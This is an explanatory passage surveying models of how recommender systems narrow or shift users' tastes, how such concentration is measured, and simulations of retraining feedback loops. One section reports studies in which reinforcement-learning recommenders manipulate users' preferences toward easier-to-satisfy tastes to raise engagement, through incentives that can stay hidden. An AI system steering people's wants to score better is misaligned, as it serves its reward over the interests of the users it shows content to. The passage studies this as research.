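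In a second simulation of 10,000 steps, the catalogue started at 100 items and either stayed almost fixed, grew with the square root of time (to 600 items) or grew in proportion to time (to about 50,000). Both oracles degenerated in all three cases because neither had to try new items. The Oracle tends to stay with items in which the user's interest has already grown, and the Optimal Oracle switches only when a new item has a larger δ, which happens less and less often. Thompson sampling stopped degenerating only with proportional growth. Random and UCB seemed to stop degenerating with square-root growth, but this probably reflects the length of the run. At that rate, a random recommender shows each original item about 130 times in 10,000 steps, and the number would keep rising in a longer run.

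### Tastes that move toward what people like

The Jiang model treats every item separately. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, return to embeddings, but give every taste and every item a length of exactly 1. The dot product of the two, which they call affinity, then lies between −1 and 1. After someone consumes an item, their taste changes in two steps:

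stretched taste = old taste + η × affinity × item

new taste = stretched taste / length of stretched taste

Here η sets how impressionable the person is. Their taste moves toward items they like and away from items they dislike, and an item at right angles to their taste has no effect on it.

Suppose that Ruth prefers football, with a taste of (0.50, 0.87), and that η is 0.2. The app shows her a bread lesson at (1, 0). Her affinity for it is 0.50, so the first step adds 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 to her cooking number and gives (0.60, 0.87). Dividing this by its length, 1.05, gives her new taste, (0.57, 0.82). The table shows how her taste changes if the app shows her only bread lessons.

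| Bread lessons shown | Affinity for bread | Affinity for football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Each lesson divides the tangent of the angle between her taste and bread by 1 + η, so her taste approaches bread very quickly.

The norm cannot grow here because the second step resets it to 1 every time. Without the reset, the norm would grow in this model too, since the first step lengthens the taste vector whenever affinity is not zero. With the reset, growth in one liking shrinks the others. Ruth's liking for football almost disappears although she has seen no football, because the model in effect gives each person a fixed total amount of liking. That assumption may fit a person's limited viewing time better than their tastes.

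High ratings are therefore very easy to get. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if a system keeps showing a user any one item for which the user has some initial affinity, its total shortfall from perfect affinity stays below a fixed amount however long it runs. An operator who looked only at ratings would see nearly the same success whether the app had found Ruth's taste or replaced it. If the app gives each user the closest available item, users who start near the same item end up with identical tastes, an outcome Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

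They therefore consider how to keep a taste close to where it began instead. Always showing the closest item fails, because the taste drifts to that item. A random mix of items can work. If two items lie 30 degrees on either side of Ruth's taste, an equal mix of them keeps pulling her taste back to the middle. The proof of convergence assumes that she becomes less impressionable over time and that the mix has one dominant direction, which must match her original taste.

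Variety alone does not guarantee this. Bread and football are at right angles, so an equal mix of the two has no dominant direction. Bread divides the tangent by 1.2 and football multiplies it by 1.2, so with a constant η, Ruth's taste would wander at random and in the long run spend most of its time close to either bread or football.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) use a still simpler attraction rule in a review, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, and each recommendation moves it part of the way toward the content:

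new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × position of the content

The system shows content at 1 to anyone whose opinion is above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach 0.84 and 0.16 after ten rounds. The review proposes making some recommendations random to keep opinions away from the extremes. But if one recommendation in five is random, the content the first user sees still averages 0.9, and the user's opinion settles at roughly that value, far from its starting point of 0.55.

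### When creators adapt too

The models so far keep items fixed while tastes change, but on a video platform, creators also respond to what gets watched. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models changes in both users and creators. Users follow a general form of the Dean and Morgenstern rule. Creators also have embeddings of length 1, which move toward the users who like their work and away from those who dislike it.

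The main theorem covers any system that gives every creator at least some minimum chance of reaching every user. If neither side changes too quickly, all users and creators eventually gather in one cluster or in two opposite ones, however many dimensions the embeddings have. The proof shows that such clusters never break up once they form, and that from almost any starting point, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to them. Because such a sequence always has some chance of occurring, one eventually does.

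This argument gives no useful estimate of the time needed. With the 100 users and 50 creators in the paper's main simulations, it guarantees only a chance of about 1 in 10^257 for each step of the sequence. In the simulations, however, creators that started from random positions in ten dimensions had almost completely polarized after 1,000 steps.

Two common ways of adding variety, a bonus for diverse recommendations and a small share of random traffic, do not prevent this outcome. Every creator can still reach every user, so the theorem applies. Limiting each user's recommendations to the k closest creators works better. Lin and colleagues measured the average overlap between creators, where 1 means that they all lie along a single line, and found 1.00 with all 50 creators available, 0.50 with k = 10 and 0.27 with k = 1. Random directions in ten dimensions would also give about 0.27, so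 with k = 1 the creators stayed as spread out as they were at the start.

The variety of what each user saw fell from 0.42 with all 50 creators to practically zero with k = 10 or below. A platform can therefore keep a wide range of content while each user sees only a narrow part of it.

These results also depend on the attraction rule. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) also models users and creators who both change, but each user has a lasting prejudice that influences their opinion, and connected users influence each other. In that model, balancing diversity and personalization does counteract clustering. The lasting prejudice is probably part of the reason, though the two models differ in other ways.

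### When repetition lowers liking

Anyone who has heard the same song five times in a row knows a different rule. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) formalize it in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*. Each item has a satiation level that rises when the system shows the item and fades when it does not. Leaving out random noise, the rule is

satiation now = γ × (satiation before + 1 if the system has just shown the item, or + 0 if not)

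enjoyment = base liking − λ × satiation

γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step, and λ is how much satiation spoils the enjoyment. With a base liking of 3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 3, four showings in a row give enjoyment of 3.00, 1.50, 0.75 and 0.38. A fifth would give 0.19. If the system instead waits one, two or three steps first, the next showing gives 1.59, 2.30 or 2.65.

Under this rule, a greedy system produces variety without being told to. Suppose Ruth likes bread and football videos equally, and both follow the numbers above. An app that always picks what she would enjoy most now will alternate between them, and her enjoyment will level off at 2 per video, whereas repeating bread would bring it down to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that when all items have the same values, the greedy choice is to cycle through them, and no other order gives more total enjoyment.

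Greedy choice is not always optimal when items differ. Suppose two items have base likings of 2.75 and 2, both with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and there are three slots to fill. The greedy system shows the better item twice and then the other, for a total of 7.00. Showing the weaker item second lets liking for the better item recover, which raises the total to 7.25.

Boredom does not rule out long runs of the same item either. In one of the paper's test settings, one item has a base liking of 10 and the next best has 4, and a greedy system would show the favourite seven times before switching. The model also treats satiation with each item separately, so a second bread lesson with a different teacher would seem entirely fresh. The paper mentions this limit and suggests linking similar items in future work. Base liking never changes in the model, so it can represent a narrowing or widening of what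 Ruth sees but not of her lasting tastes.

Curmei and colleagues compare three rules within a single framework, each based on an effect from psychology:

- Mere exposure: taste moves a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever the system shows, whether or not the person likes it.
- Operant conditioning: taste moves toward an item that turns out better than the person's recent experience and away from one that turns out worse.
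- Hedonic adaptation: taste moves back toward a fixed baseline, whatever the system shows.

Mere exposure moves a person's taste toward content the person dislikes, whereas the Dean and Morgenstern rule moves it further away. Ruth began with a taste of (0.4, 0.2) and a score of −0.40 for chess. If mere exposure moves her taste a tenth of the way toward a chess lesson at (−1, 0), her score for chess rises to −0.26.

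Tastes cannot grow without limit under any of the three rules, because each new taste is essentially a weighted average of the old taste and a fixed set of points. An average cannot lie outside the region spanned by the points it combines. A taste can still collapse onto one item. In simulations of mere exposure, a greedy recommender drew the user's taste to the single item it kept showing, while random recommendations kept the taste near the centre of the catalogue.

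The model of operant conditioning produced swings in taste instead. A greedy system finds something the user enjoys, and the pleasant surprise strengthens the taste. The system shows more of the same until the user comes to expect that much enjoyment. Then a slightly disappointing item weakens the taste, and because expectations fall slowly, each further item disappoints as well. The taste drops to almost nothing before another replaces it. The authors found no record of such swings in the psychological literature, and they suggest that their formula could be at fault.

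These models differ on when liking falls. With satiation, it falls when showings come faster than the user can recover. With operant conditioning, it falls once content no longer exceeds the user's expectations, and with hedonic adaptation, it falls whenever it is above its baseline. Familiarity may also matter. In experiments that Curmei and colleagues cite, people found unfamiliar product shapes more attractive with each viewing, but enjoyed a song less after a minute than after ten seconds.

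The patterns stayed much the same when the recommender had perfect information about the user's taste, so the paper attributes them mainly to the rule of behaviour and not to errors in the recommender's estimate. The paper does not test any of the three rules on data from a working recommender.

### Systems that gain by changing tastes

A greedy recommender chooses items that match what the user likes now. A system can instead be trained to maximize total engagement over a long period, usually through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Such a system can increase engagement by changing a user's tastes if some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

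*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates changing tastes. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and users adjust their tastes to suit what they expect the system to offer. All users start at around 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees choose more predictably, so a system can get more engagement from them.

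The paper scores each system's recommendations in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Items valued by | Short-sighted system | Long-run system | Long-run system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Taste under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

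The long-run system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but that engagement came from items that had about zero value by the users' original tastes. The penalized version, which also had to do well on the second and third measures, shifted tastes much less and got somewhat less engagement.

The short-sighted system shifted users' tastes in the same direction as the long-run one, though less strongly. Its training counted only users' immediate reactions, so it had no incentive to change their tastes. But it showed people what suited them at that moment, and they adapted to what they had come to expect. Tastes would therefore still shift if the incentive were removed.

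The simulation shows that a system can act on such an incentive, but not how often real systems do. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose the setting to produce this behavior. Users' tastes also drifted under random recommendations, toward the opposite region of the circle, so the comparison with those recommendations is not neutral. Carroll and colleagues also do not want a system that tries to keep everyone's tastes exactly as they are.

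Curmei and colleagues describe another system that gains by moving tastes. It shows only items that lie in the direction its estimate of the user's taste has just moved. Under mere exposure, this moves the user's taste in circles. The system beats an ordinary softmax recommender on both average ratings and the variety of items consumed, so its operator could easily see it as an improvement.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when a system behaves as if it were not there, and warns that changing the training method can make the system act on it. An engineer could unintentionally turn a harmless recommender into one that steers its users. The paper's remedy worked in small test cases but not very well in experiments with content recommendation.

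It is unclear what goal a system should have if it can change what people want, as a recommender can. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight possible goals for such systems and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

How much this matters today depends on how many platforms train their recommender systems for long-term results. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described such training as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. In 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning methods remain largely experimental and that few production systems use them. If so, the side effects of systems trained for short-term results are the more pressing concern for now.

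The models are still far from complete. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) finds only limited recent work in which both the recommender and the users change. De Pasquale and colleagues add that much of the literature treats each user in isolation, although people also pick up tastes and opinions from one another.

The table below sets out what each rule implies for tastes.

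| Rule | What stays fixed | Do tastes narrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks raise interest and skips lower it (Jiang and colleagues) | The size of each item's effect | Yes, for items the system keeps showing; a fast-growing catalogue can prevent it |
| Liked items attract and disliked ones repel (Dean and Morgenstern) | Items and the length of the taste | Yes, if the system repeats one item; a suitable mix can hold the taste in place |
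| The same, with creators who adapt (Lin and colleagues) | The length of all embeddings | Yes, to one or two clusters if every creator can reach every user |
| Opinion moves toward the content shown (De Pasquale and colleagues) | The strength of the pull | Yes, to 0 or 1 under matched content; random content stops it short |
| Exposure alone attracts (Curmei and colleagues) | Items | Yes under greedy recommendation, no under random |
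| Surprise attracts or repels (Curmei and colleagues) | Items | For a while, followed by a collapse and a new taste |
| Repetition tires and rest restores (Liu and colleagues) | Base liking | No, although a strong favourite can still dominate what people see |
| Taste returns to a baseline (Curmei and colleagues) | The baseline | No |
| Users adapt to what they expect to see (Carroll and colleagues) | Which tastes are easiest to satisfy | Yes in the example, and more under long-run training |

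## How concentration is measured

Researchers can read a simulated user's taste from the equations of the models in the previous section, but they can't observe a real person's taste directly. Studies of recommenders therefore rely on proxies for taste or exposure. When one of these proxies rises, the user's taste may have narrowed, the feed may have narrowed, or the system may only have become more certain of its estimate of the user's taste.

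### Measures from inside the model

Kalimeris and colleagues use three measures, all based on embeddings. Only the platform can compute them on a live service, because outsiders can't see the embeddings or the scores.

The embedding norm is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the user embedding. Ruth's norm starts at √(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.45 and reaches 1.13 after two bread lessons. A larger norm generally means that the system predicts stronger likes and dislikes.

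Average predicted liking also tracks the system's estimate. It is the average predicted chance of liking, computed separately for items with positive scores ("likable") and items with negative scores ("non-likable"). Kalimeris and colleagues treat a widening gap between the two averages as a sign of an echo chamber. That is reasonable in their simulations, where the user's true liking is assumed to depend on the prediction. On a real platform, the gap would reflect only the system's predictions. Items are also regrouped at every step, so the averages don't show when an item changes groups by going from slightly liked to slightly disliked.

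Correlated-item mass measures exposure as the total chance that a user is shown any of the 5% of items most similar to the user's initial embedding. Similarity here is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by both their lengths, which compares only their directions and runs from −1 to 1. Random recommendations would give a mass of 5%. In one of Kalimeris and colleagues' datasets, which has 10,208 films, the top 5% is about 510 films.

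### Two ways to narrow the same feed

A feed's concentration depends on how evenly the system spreads its recommendations over items. Entropy measures this evenness, and a simple conversion makes it easier to interpret:

entropy = −(sum over items of share × ln(share))

effective number of items = e^entropy

The effective number of items is the number of equally likely items that would have the same entropy as the actual distribution of recommendations. It is 4 if four items each take 25% of the slots, and 1 if a single item takes every slot.

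Suppose an app has four items, which score 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for some user. If the user embedding doubles in length without changing direction, every score doubles.

| Norm, relative to the start | β | Top item's share | Effective number of items | Average predicted liking: likable, non-likable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 46% | 3.5 | 68%, 38% |
| 2 | 1 | 64% | 2.6 | 81%, 27% |
| 4 | 1 | 86% | 1.6 | 93%, 12% |
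| 1 | 4 | 86% | 1.6 | 68%, 38% |

The softmax multiplies each score by β, so quadrupling β narrows the feed as much as quadrupling the norm does. The concentration of the recommendations therefore depends on β as well as the norm. A user with a norm of 4 in an app with a β of 0.25 would get the same feed as in the first row.

Predicted liking distinguishes the two cases because it doesn't depend on β. In the last row, exposure narrows while the estimate stays the same. Norm and concentration can also respond to a setting in opposite ways. In Kalimeris and colleagues' simulations with artificial items, a higher β slowed the growth of the norm but made recommendations concentrate faster.

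### Measures from what people see and choose

Anyone with a record of what an app showed a person, or of what the person chose, can compute entropy without access to the model. *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations*, a 2026 user study, for example, applies it to the films participants selected. But entropy ignores similarity, so four bread lessons with four teachers count as four separate items. Researchers can count categories instead, but the result then depends on how they define the categories.

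The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unequal a set of counts is. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, use this form:

Gini = (sum over all ordered pairs of items of |count of one − count of the other|) / (2 × n² × average count)

Here n is the number of items. A Gini of 0 means all items have equal counts, and a value near 1 means one item out of many has nearly the entire total. The Gini is 0.29, 0.50 and 0.67 for the recommendation shares in the first three rows of the table.

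Barlacchi and colleagues compute an individual Gini from each user's history and a collective Gini from total consumption across the catalogue. The individual version leaves out items the user has never consumed, so a person who plays one song a hundred times gets a Gini of 0, the same as a person who plays a hundred songs once each.

Coverage is a simpler collective measure. *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (2019) defines it as the number of distinct items the system recommends to at least one user, divided by the number it could recommend. Each recommended item counts once, however many users it reaches.

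The average distance between items in a list measures how varied the items on one screen are. With distance defined as 1 minus cosine similarity, a list of bread, stadium food and football from Ruth's app averages 0.53, and a list of three identical bread embeddings averages 0. The measure covers only a single list, so an app that showed Ruth the same varied list every day would score well.

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* follows users over time. It compares the mix of film genres in a user's current profile with the mix at the start, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

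divergence = sum over genres of [ initial share × ln(initial share / current share) ]

If Ruth's history goes from half cooking and half football to 90% cooking, the divergence is 0.51. If it goes from 90% cooking to 90% football, the divergence is 1.76, although her viewing is just as narrow as before. The divergence reflects any change in the profile, including one that makes it broader. According to the paper, it captures a shift in how the system represents users' preferences, not in their intrinsic preferences.

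Jaccard overlap compares two users:

overlap = number of items in both histories / number of items in at least one history

If two people have each watched four videos, two of them the same, their overlap is two shared videos out of six different ones, or 0.33. The average over all pairs of users shows whether users are becoming alike, but not how varied any one person's viewing is. Differences in history length also limit the overlap, because a person with 10 items and a person with 100 can't have an overlap above 0.1.

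| Measure | What it tracks | Who can compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding norm | Estimate | Platform only |
| Average predicted liking | Estimate | Platform only |
| Correlated-item mass | Exposure, relative to the initial estimate | Platform only |
| Entropy and effective number | Exposure or consumption, depending on the data | Platform, or outsiders with records from volunteers or test accounts |
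| Individual Gini | One person's consumption | Platform, or outsiders with volunteers' records |
| Collective Gini | Everyone's consumption | Platform; outsiders can estimate it from a large sample |
| Coverage | Exposure across all users | Platform; outsiders see only part of it |
| Distance within a list | Exposure at one moment | Both, if outsiders have their own way to compare items |
| Divergence from the initial genre profile | Change in recorded consumption | Both, if the records go back far enough |
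| Jaccard overlap | Likeness between users' consumption | Both, with records from many users |

None of these measures tracks taste directly. Consumption comes closest, but it also depends on what the app offers. Outsiders can sometimes get good consumption data. Barlacchi and colleagues, for example, used the Amazon purchase histories of 5,027 American volunteers and the listening records of 992 users of the music site Last.fm.

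### Why an embedding can grow longer

The 2021 proof that the norm rises at every update applies to users whose tastes always exceed the system's estimate. Norms also grow for reasons unrelated to changing tastes.

Measured concentration may rise simply because the system is learning a user's taste. For the user with a fixed taste in the two-item example, the norm nearly tripled before the prediction matched the taste. Correlated-item mass, which in that example is the chance of being shown item +1, rose from 65% to 84%.

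Longer training has a similar effect. When Loveland and colleagues trained recommenders, cosine similarities settled early, while dot products kept rising. *Cross-Day Compatibility of Daily Item Embeddings* (Wang, 2026) reports such growth in an advertising system at LY Corporation when each day's training continued from the previous day's item embeddings. On the first day, these embeddings were on average 42% longer than ones trained from scratch, and by the eighth day 103% longer. Rescaling them every day kept the excess to 8%, and the system ranked ads at least as well, so the extra length seems to have carried little useful information.

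An embedding's length can also reflect the item's popularity. Loveland and colleagues trace this to the way engineers usually apply weight decay, which shrinks every item embedding at each training step. Only the embeddings of items in the current batch also get an update that lengthens them. Popular items appear in more batches, so their embeddings end up longer. Without weight decay, the link was much weaker. The same reasoning suggests that very active users could get longer embeddings than occasional ones, though the evidence covers only items.

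The direction of an item's embedding also reflects its popularity. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) finds that popular and unpopular items lie apart along one main direction of the embedding space. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) splits the table of all predicted scores into patterns ordered by strength. In every model and dataset tested, the strongest pattern had a cosine similarity above 0.98 with item popularity.

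This pattern also grew fastest in training, and many of the weaker ones were still growing at the end. A model that stops training early therefore recommends more hits, so the length of training can alter exposure even if no user has changed. If a user embedding grows along the popularity direction, the system is predicting that the user will like hits more in general, which is different from amplifying a personal taste.

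### Different embeddings, same predictions

A factorization's predictions depend only on the dot products of user and item embeddings, and many sets of embeddings give the same dot products. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, distinguish two ways to change embeddings without changing the predictions. One is to rotate all the embeddings together, which preserves their norms and cosines. The other is to rescale them by multiplying one coordinate of every user embedding by some factor and dividing the same coordinate of every item embedding by that factor, which changes the norms and cosines.

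If the engineers of Ruth's app double every user's cooking number and halve every item's, all scores and recommendations stay the same. With only four items, the correlated-item mass here covers the closest item instead of the top 5%.

| | Original numbers | Rescaled numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's initial embedding | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Her initial norm | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Cosine similarity to bread | 0.89 | 0.97 |
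| Cosine similarity to stadium food | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Correlated-item mass, start to round two | 30% to 26% | 37% to 63% |

In the original numbers, the item closest to Ruth's initial embedding is the tour of the food stalls, and its share falls as bread's share grows. Correlated-item mass therefore falls, even though the feed is narrowing and the effective number of items drops from 3.6 to 2.5. The measure can miss narrowing whenever the feed concentrates on something other than the initial best match, such as a new interest. In the rescaled numbers, the closest item is bread, so the same two rounds look like strong concentration.

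The penalty used in training determines whether the embeddings can be rescaled arbitrarily. Steck and colleagues show that penalizing the user and item embeddings separately, as Koren and colleagues' formula does, prevents this and allows only rotation. Penalizing the products of the embeddings allows any rescaling. In one extreme case, rescaling makes the cosine similarity between any two different items zero.

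Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the fault lies in the training, not in cosine similarity. Fixing item embeddings at length 1 during training removes the problem, but normalizing them to length 1 afterwards doesn't, because rescaling during training has already changed their directions. If a system also fixes the length of its user embeddings, the norm is constant and can't measure anything.

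Retraining makes comparisons over time harder still, because a model trained from scratch usually ends up with a differently rotated embedding space. In *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025) compared user embeddings from versions of a Netflix model trained two weeks apart. The average cosine similarity between a user's old and new embeddings was 0.013, close to the zero expected for unrelated vectors.

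They corrected the misalignment between versions in two steps. The first rewrites each version's embeddings in a standard form, which also removes arbitrary rescaling, and the second rotates them to match a reference version as closely as possible. Neither step changes the dot products. After alignment, the similarity for users was 0.82 at two weeks and 0.75 at four weeks. For items it was 0.82 both times, so the drop for users between two and four weeks may reflect new behaviour, while part of the remaining gap probably comes from retraining. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) finds the same misalignment between successive versions of a film recommender. It also finds that transformations less strict than rotation align versions more closely but distort the relationships within each version.

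Kalimeris and colleagues keep item embeddings fixed, so they don't need to align them. A live platform could also avoid alignment by saving its list of correlated items at the start and tracking their share of recommendations, but the list would go out of date as new items replaced old ones.

### Counts that accumulate

Measures based on a person's whole history can rise even when the person's habits stay the same. For example, a listener might play ten songs a month, with six plays going to the same favourite and one to each of four songs they have never heard before. Each month alone has a Gini of 0.40. Over a year, the favourite has 72 plays and 48 other songs have one each, for a Gini of 0.58. The rise suggests that the listener's taste is narrowing, although they have discovered four new songs every month.

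In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, the individual Gini rose over time at every adoption rate. Their formula counts how often each item appears in a user's history, so accumulation may explain part of the rise. The Gini rose even at an adoption rate of zero, where simulated users ignore recommendations, so recommendations can't be the only cause.

A falling Gini can also be misleading. With one of the recommenders, simulated Last.fm users who relied entirely on recommendations had lower individual Ginis, but the number of listeners per item barely changed. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that these users were spreading their plays more evenly over music they already knew rather than exploring new music.

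Separate time windows solve the problem of accumulation if each contains the same number of choices. Otherwise, the windows with fewer choices can make a person's tastes look narrower than they are. Someone who watched five videos last week can't have an effective number above five, however broad their tastes are.

### Do the measures match what people notice?

A feed that scores as varied on some formula may still feel repetitive. According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, researchers often measure variety by the distance between items in a list without checking that their similarity function agrees with people's own judgements. The traditional version of this measure also ignores order, so a list gets the same score whether its one unusual item comes first or last. People notice large differences in variety between lists but are less reliable at spotting small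 ones.

Questionnaires can capture aspects that item counts leave out. Participants in the film study that used entropy also reported whether the recommendations suited a wide variety of moods. Ten dramas might suit many moods, although a genre count would put them all in one category.

Another approach, calibration, compares the mix of recommendations with the mix in the user's history. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) describes a small trial of a shopping app in which people rated calibrated suggestions slightly above suggestions chosen for diversity, and both well above suggestions chosen purely for similarity. It also cites evidence that people notice popularity bias when it means a mismatch with their own taste for popular items. Calibration can't detect amplification by itself, because if a user's history has already narrowed, a perfectly calibrated feed will be equally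 narrow.

Software for comparing recommenders now offers many of these measures together. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) includes the distance between items in a list and the Gini coefficient, which it counts among the most prominent measures of diversity, along with calibration and others drawn from theories of democracy. More measures of exposure describe the feed more fully but are little help in determining whether a user's taste has changed.

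### Telling the three kinds of narrowing apart

An operator needs at least one measure each of the estimate, the exposure and the taste. For the estimate, predicted liking of a fixed set of items works better than the estimate's norm, because β, rotation and rescaling don't affect it. For exposure, the operator could compute the effective number of categories in every 500 recommendations and record each category's share.

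Taste is the hardest to measure. One way to measure it is to fill a few slots with items drawn at random from the catalogue and record how people react. If one slot in fifty is random, Ruth will still see an occasional football video even when the app has almost stopped recommending them. The table shows what each kind of narrowing would look like for football.

| What narrows | Predicted liking | Share of ordinary slots | Liking in random slots |
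|---|---|---|---|
| Only the estimate | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| Only exposure (a filter bubble) | Steady | Falls | Steady |
| Only the taste | Steady at first | Steady at first | Falls |
| All three, as in preference amplification | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Random slots provide little data on any one person. If Ruth watched 100 videos a day and a quarter of the catalogue were football, she would see about 15 random football videos a month. If her true finishing rate for football were 70%, the rate measured from those 15 videos would typically be off by about 12 percentage points, so the operator would have to average over many users. Reactions in these slots also reflect taste imperfectly, since Ruth might skip a football video because she opened the app to learn about bread.

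Outside researchers can ask volunteers to rate a random selection of items every few months and compare the ratings with what the app showed those volunteers. They can't insert random items into the app's recommendations or see the system's estimate of each volunteer's preferences.

The pattern in the last row could also arise if Ruth loses interest in football for reasons of her own, and the app then lowers its estimate and shows her less of it. A sign of this would be her liking in random slots falling first. Comparing her with similar people who received different recommendations would give stronger evidence.

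## Simulations of recommenders that retrain on their own data

In a simulation, the researcher sets each user's tastes and can rerun the same users under different recommenders, or under none. The operator of a real platform can only estimate users' tastes and cannot rerun the same week with a different recommender. But the researcher also has to decide how simulated users choose, and the results below depend heavily on that decision.

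### The 2021 model with larger catalogues

Kalimeris and colleagues ran their model, in which a user's likes and dislikes are always stronger than the system estimates, on four catalogues. Two were artificial, with 100,000 items each. In one, the numbers in the item embeddings were spread evenly between −1 and 1. In the other, 99% of the items had numbers between −1 and 0.8, and the remaining 1%, which stood for problematic content, had numbers between 0.8 and 1. The other two catalogues came from real ratings of 10,208 films on MovieLens and 982 songs on Yahoo. For each real catalogue, the researchers took the 50 users with the most ratings, counted 3.5 stars or more as a like, and used matrix factorization to compute the starting embeddings.

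The embeddings had 15 dimensions. The simulations ran for 200 rounds on the artificial catalogues and 750 on the real ones, with β between 0.5 and 2 and γ between 0.2 and 0.8. In every run, the norm kept growing, as Lemma 2 guarantees for this kind of user, and the system came to show mostly items similar to the user's initial embedding. The tests on film and song data are only partly realistic, because the data supply the items and the starting point, but the users' later reactions follow the formula.

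In the simulations, a higher β made recommendations concentrate faster. It also made the norm grow more slowly on the artificial catalogues but faster on the films and songs.

The drift function may explain the slower growth. Suppose that in the evenly spread catalogue, the user embedding has reached a norm of 3, with equal components in all 15 dimensions. By the model's equations, a system with a β of 0.5 shows items with an average score of about 1.5. Many have moderate scores, at which the user's taste still shifts noticeably. With a β of 2, the average score is about 5.2, where drift is practically zero. The feed is then very narrow, but the estimate hardly moves. Scores on the real catalogues may have stayed in the range where drift is stronger.

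Kalimeris and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the length of the embeddings from 5 to 60 numbers. Longer embeddings usually made the norm grow a little faster. In the catalogue with problematic content, however, the norm of users who started out leaning toward that content barely moved, because their feeds already consisted almost entirely of it. With 60 numbers averaging 0.15 in the starting embedding, a problematic item scores about 8. At a β of 1, the system would show such items roughly 98% of the time before receiving any feedback.

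Users with a higher γ had faster-growing norms and narrower feeds. Kalimeris and colleagues infer that the strength of these effects ultimately depends on the user. But they chose γ themselves, so they are restating their assumption that some people reinforce their tastes more than others.

All of these runs use the average update over everything the system might show. In a more realistic version, the user reacted to 30 sampled items per round. The norm still grew in every case, but narrowing was less evident and varied widely with the user embedding's starting point. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which the researchers also cut from 1 to 0.1. At the lower rate, 200 rounds moved the embedding, on average, only about as far as 20 rounds had before.

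The item embeddings stay fixed, so this is updating rather than full retraining. When a real system retrains, it usually also recomputes the item embeddings from everyone's reactions, so Ruth's choices can change what other people see.

### Retraining on everyone's choices

Chaney and colleagues simulated whole communities to study what they call algorithmic confounding. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit that re-runs their experiment, describes this as training a recommender on behaviour that its earlier recommendations have influenced.

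Each community had 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items arrived at every step. At each step, every user took one item, and never the same one twice. Users knew, on average, 98% of the value that an item would have for them. They took the item with the greatest appeal:

appeal = known value × (position in the list)^(−0.8)

Under this rule, an item in second place keeps 57% of its value and one in tenth place keeps 16%. If Ruth followed the rule, she would choose a football video in tenth place over a bread lesson in first place only if she expected to like the video more than six times as much. The order of the list can change what people choose, even when they know their own tastes almost perfectly.

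People with similar tastes should choose some of the same things, so Chaney and colleagues measured how much more users' choices overlapped under other systems than under an ideal one that ranks items by their true value to each user. These other systems ranked items by popularity, by their attributes, by matrix factorization, by the choices of a user's friends, or at random.

They trained each system either once, after 50 steps, or at every step from the tenth onward. (The paper describes these schedules as lasting 100 steps, but elsewhere gives the length of a simulation as 1,000.) After a single training, each user overlapped slightly more with their nearest neighbour than under the ideal system, but the excess soon disappeared. With repeated training, the excess kept growing under every system except the random one. The two schedules also differ in how much data the first training uses,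 but the continued growth suggests that the repetition is the cause.

Users paired at random became more alike too. The effect was largest for the popularity ranking and smallest for the system based on item attributes. The added similarity did not make the recommendations more useful. Under all the algorithms, users who got less value than the ideal system would have given them generally resembled their nearest neighbours more. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, because a short embedding represents them poorly.

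Because tastes stay fixed, these users are in filter bubbles, and their choices move away from what they would have liked best.

### Profiles that drift toward the majority

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* starts from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 MovieLens users. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender trains on the ratings so far and gives every user a list of films. The user picks a film with a probability that falls exponentially with its rank, and the simulation adds the film to the user's profile with an invented rating. The simulated users choose by position alone and have no tastes apart from their profiles.

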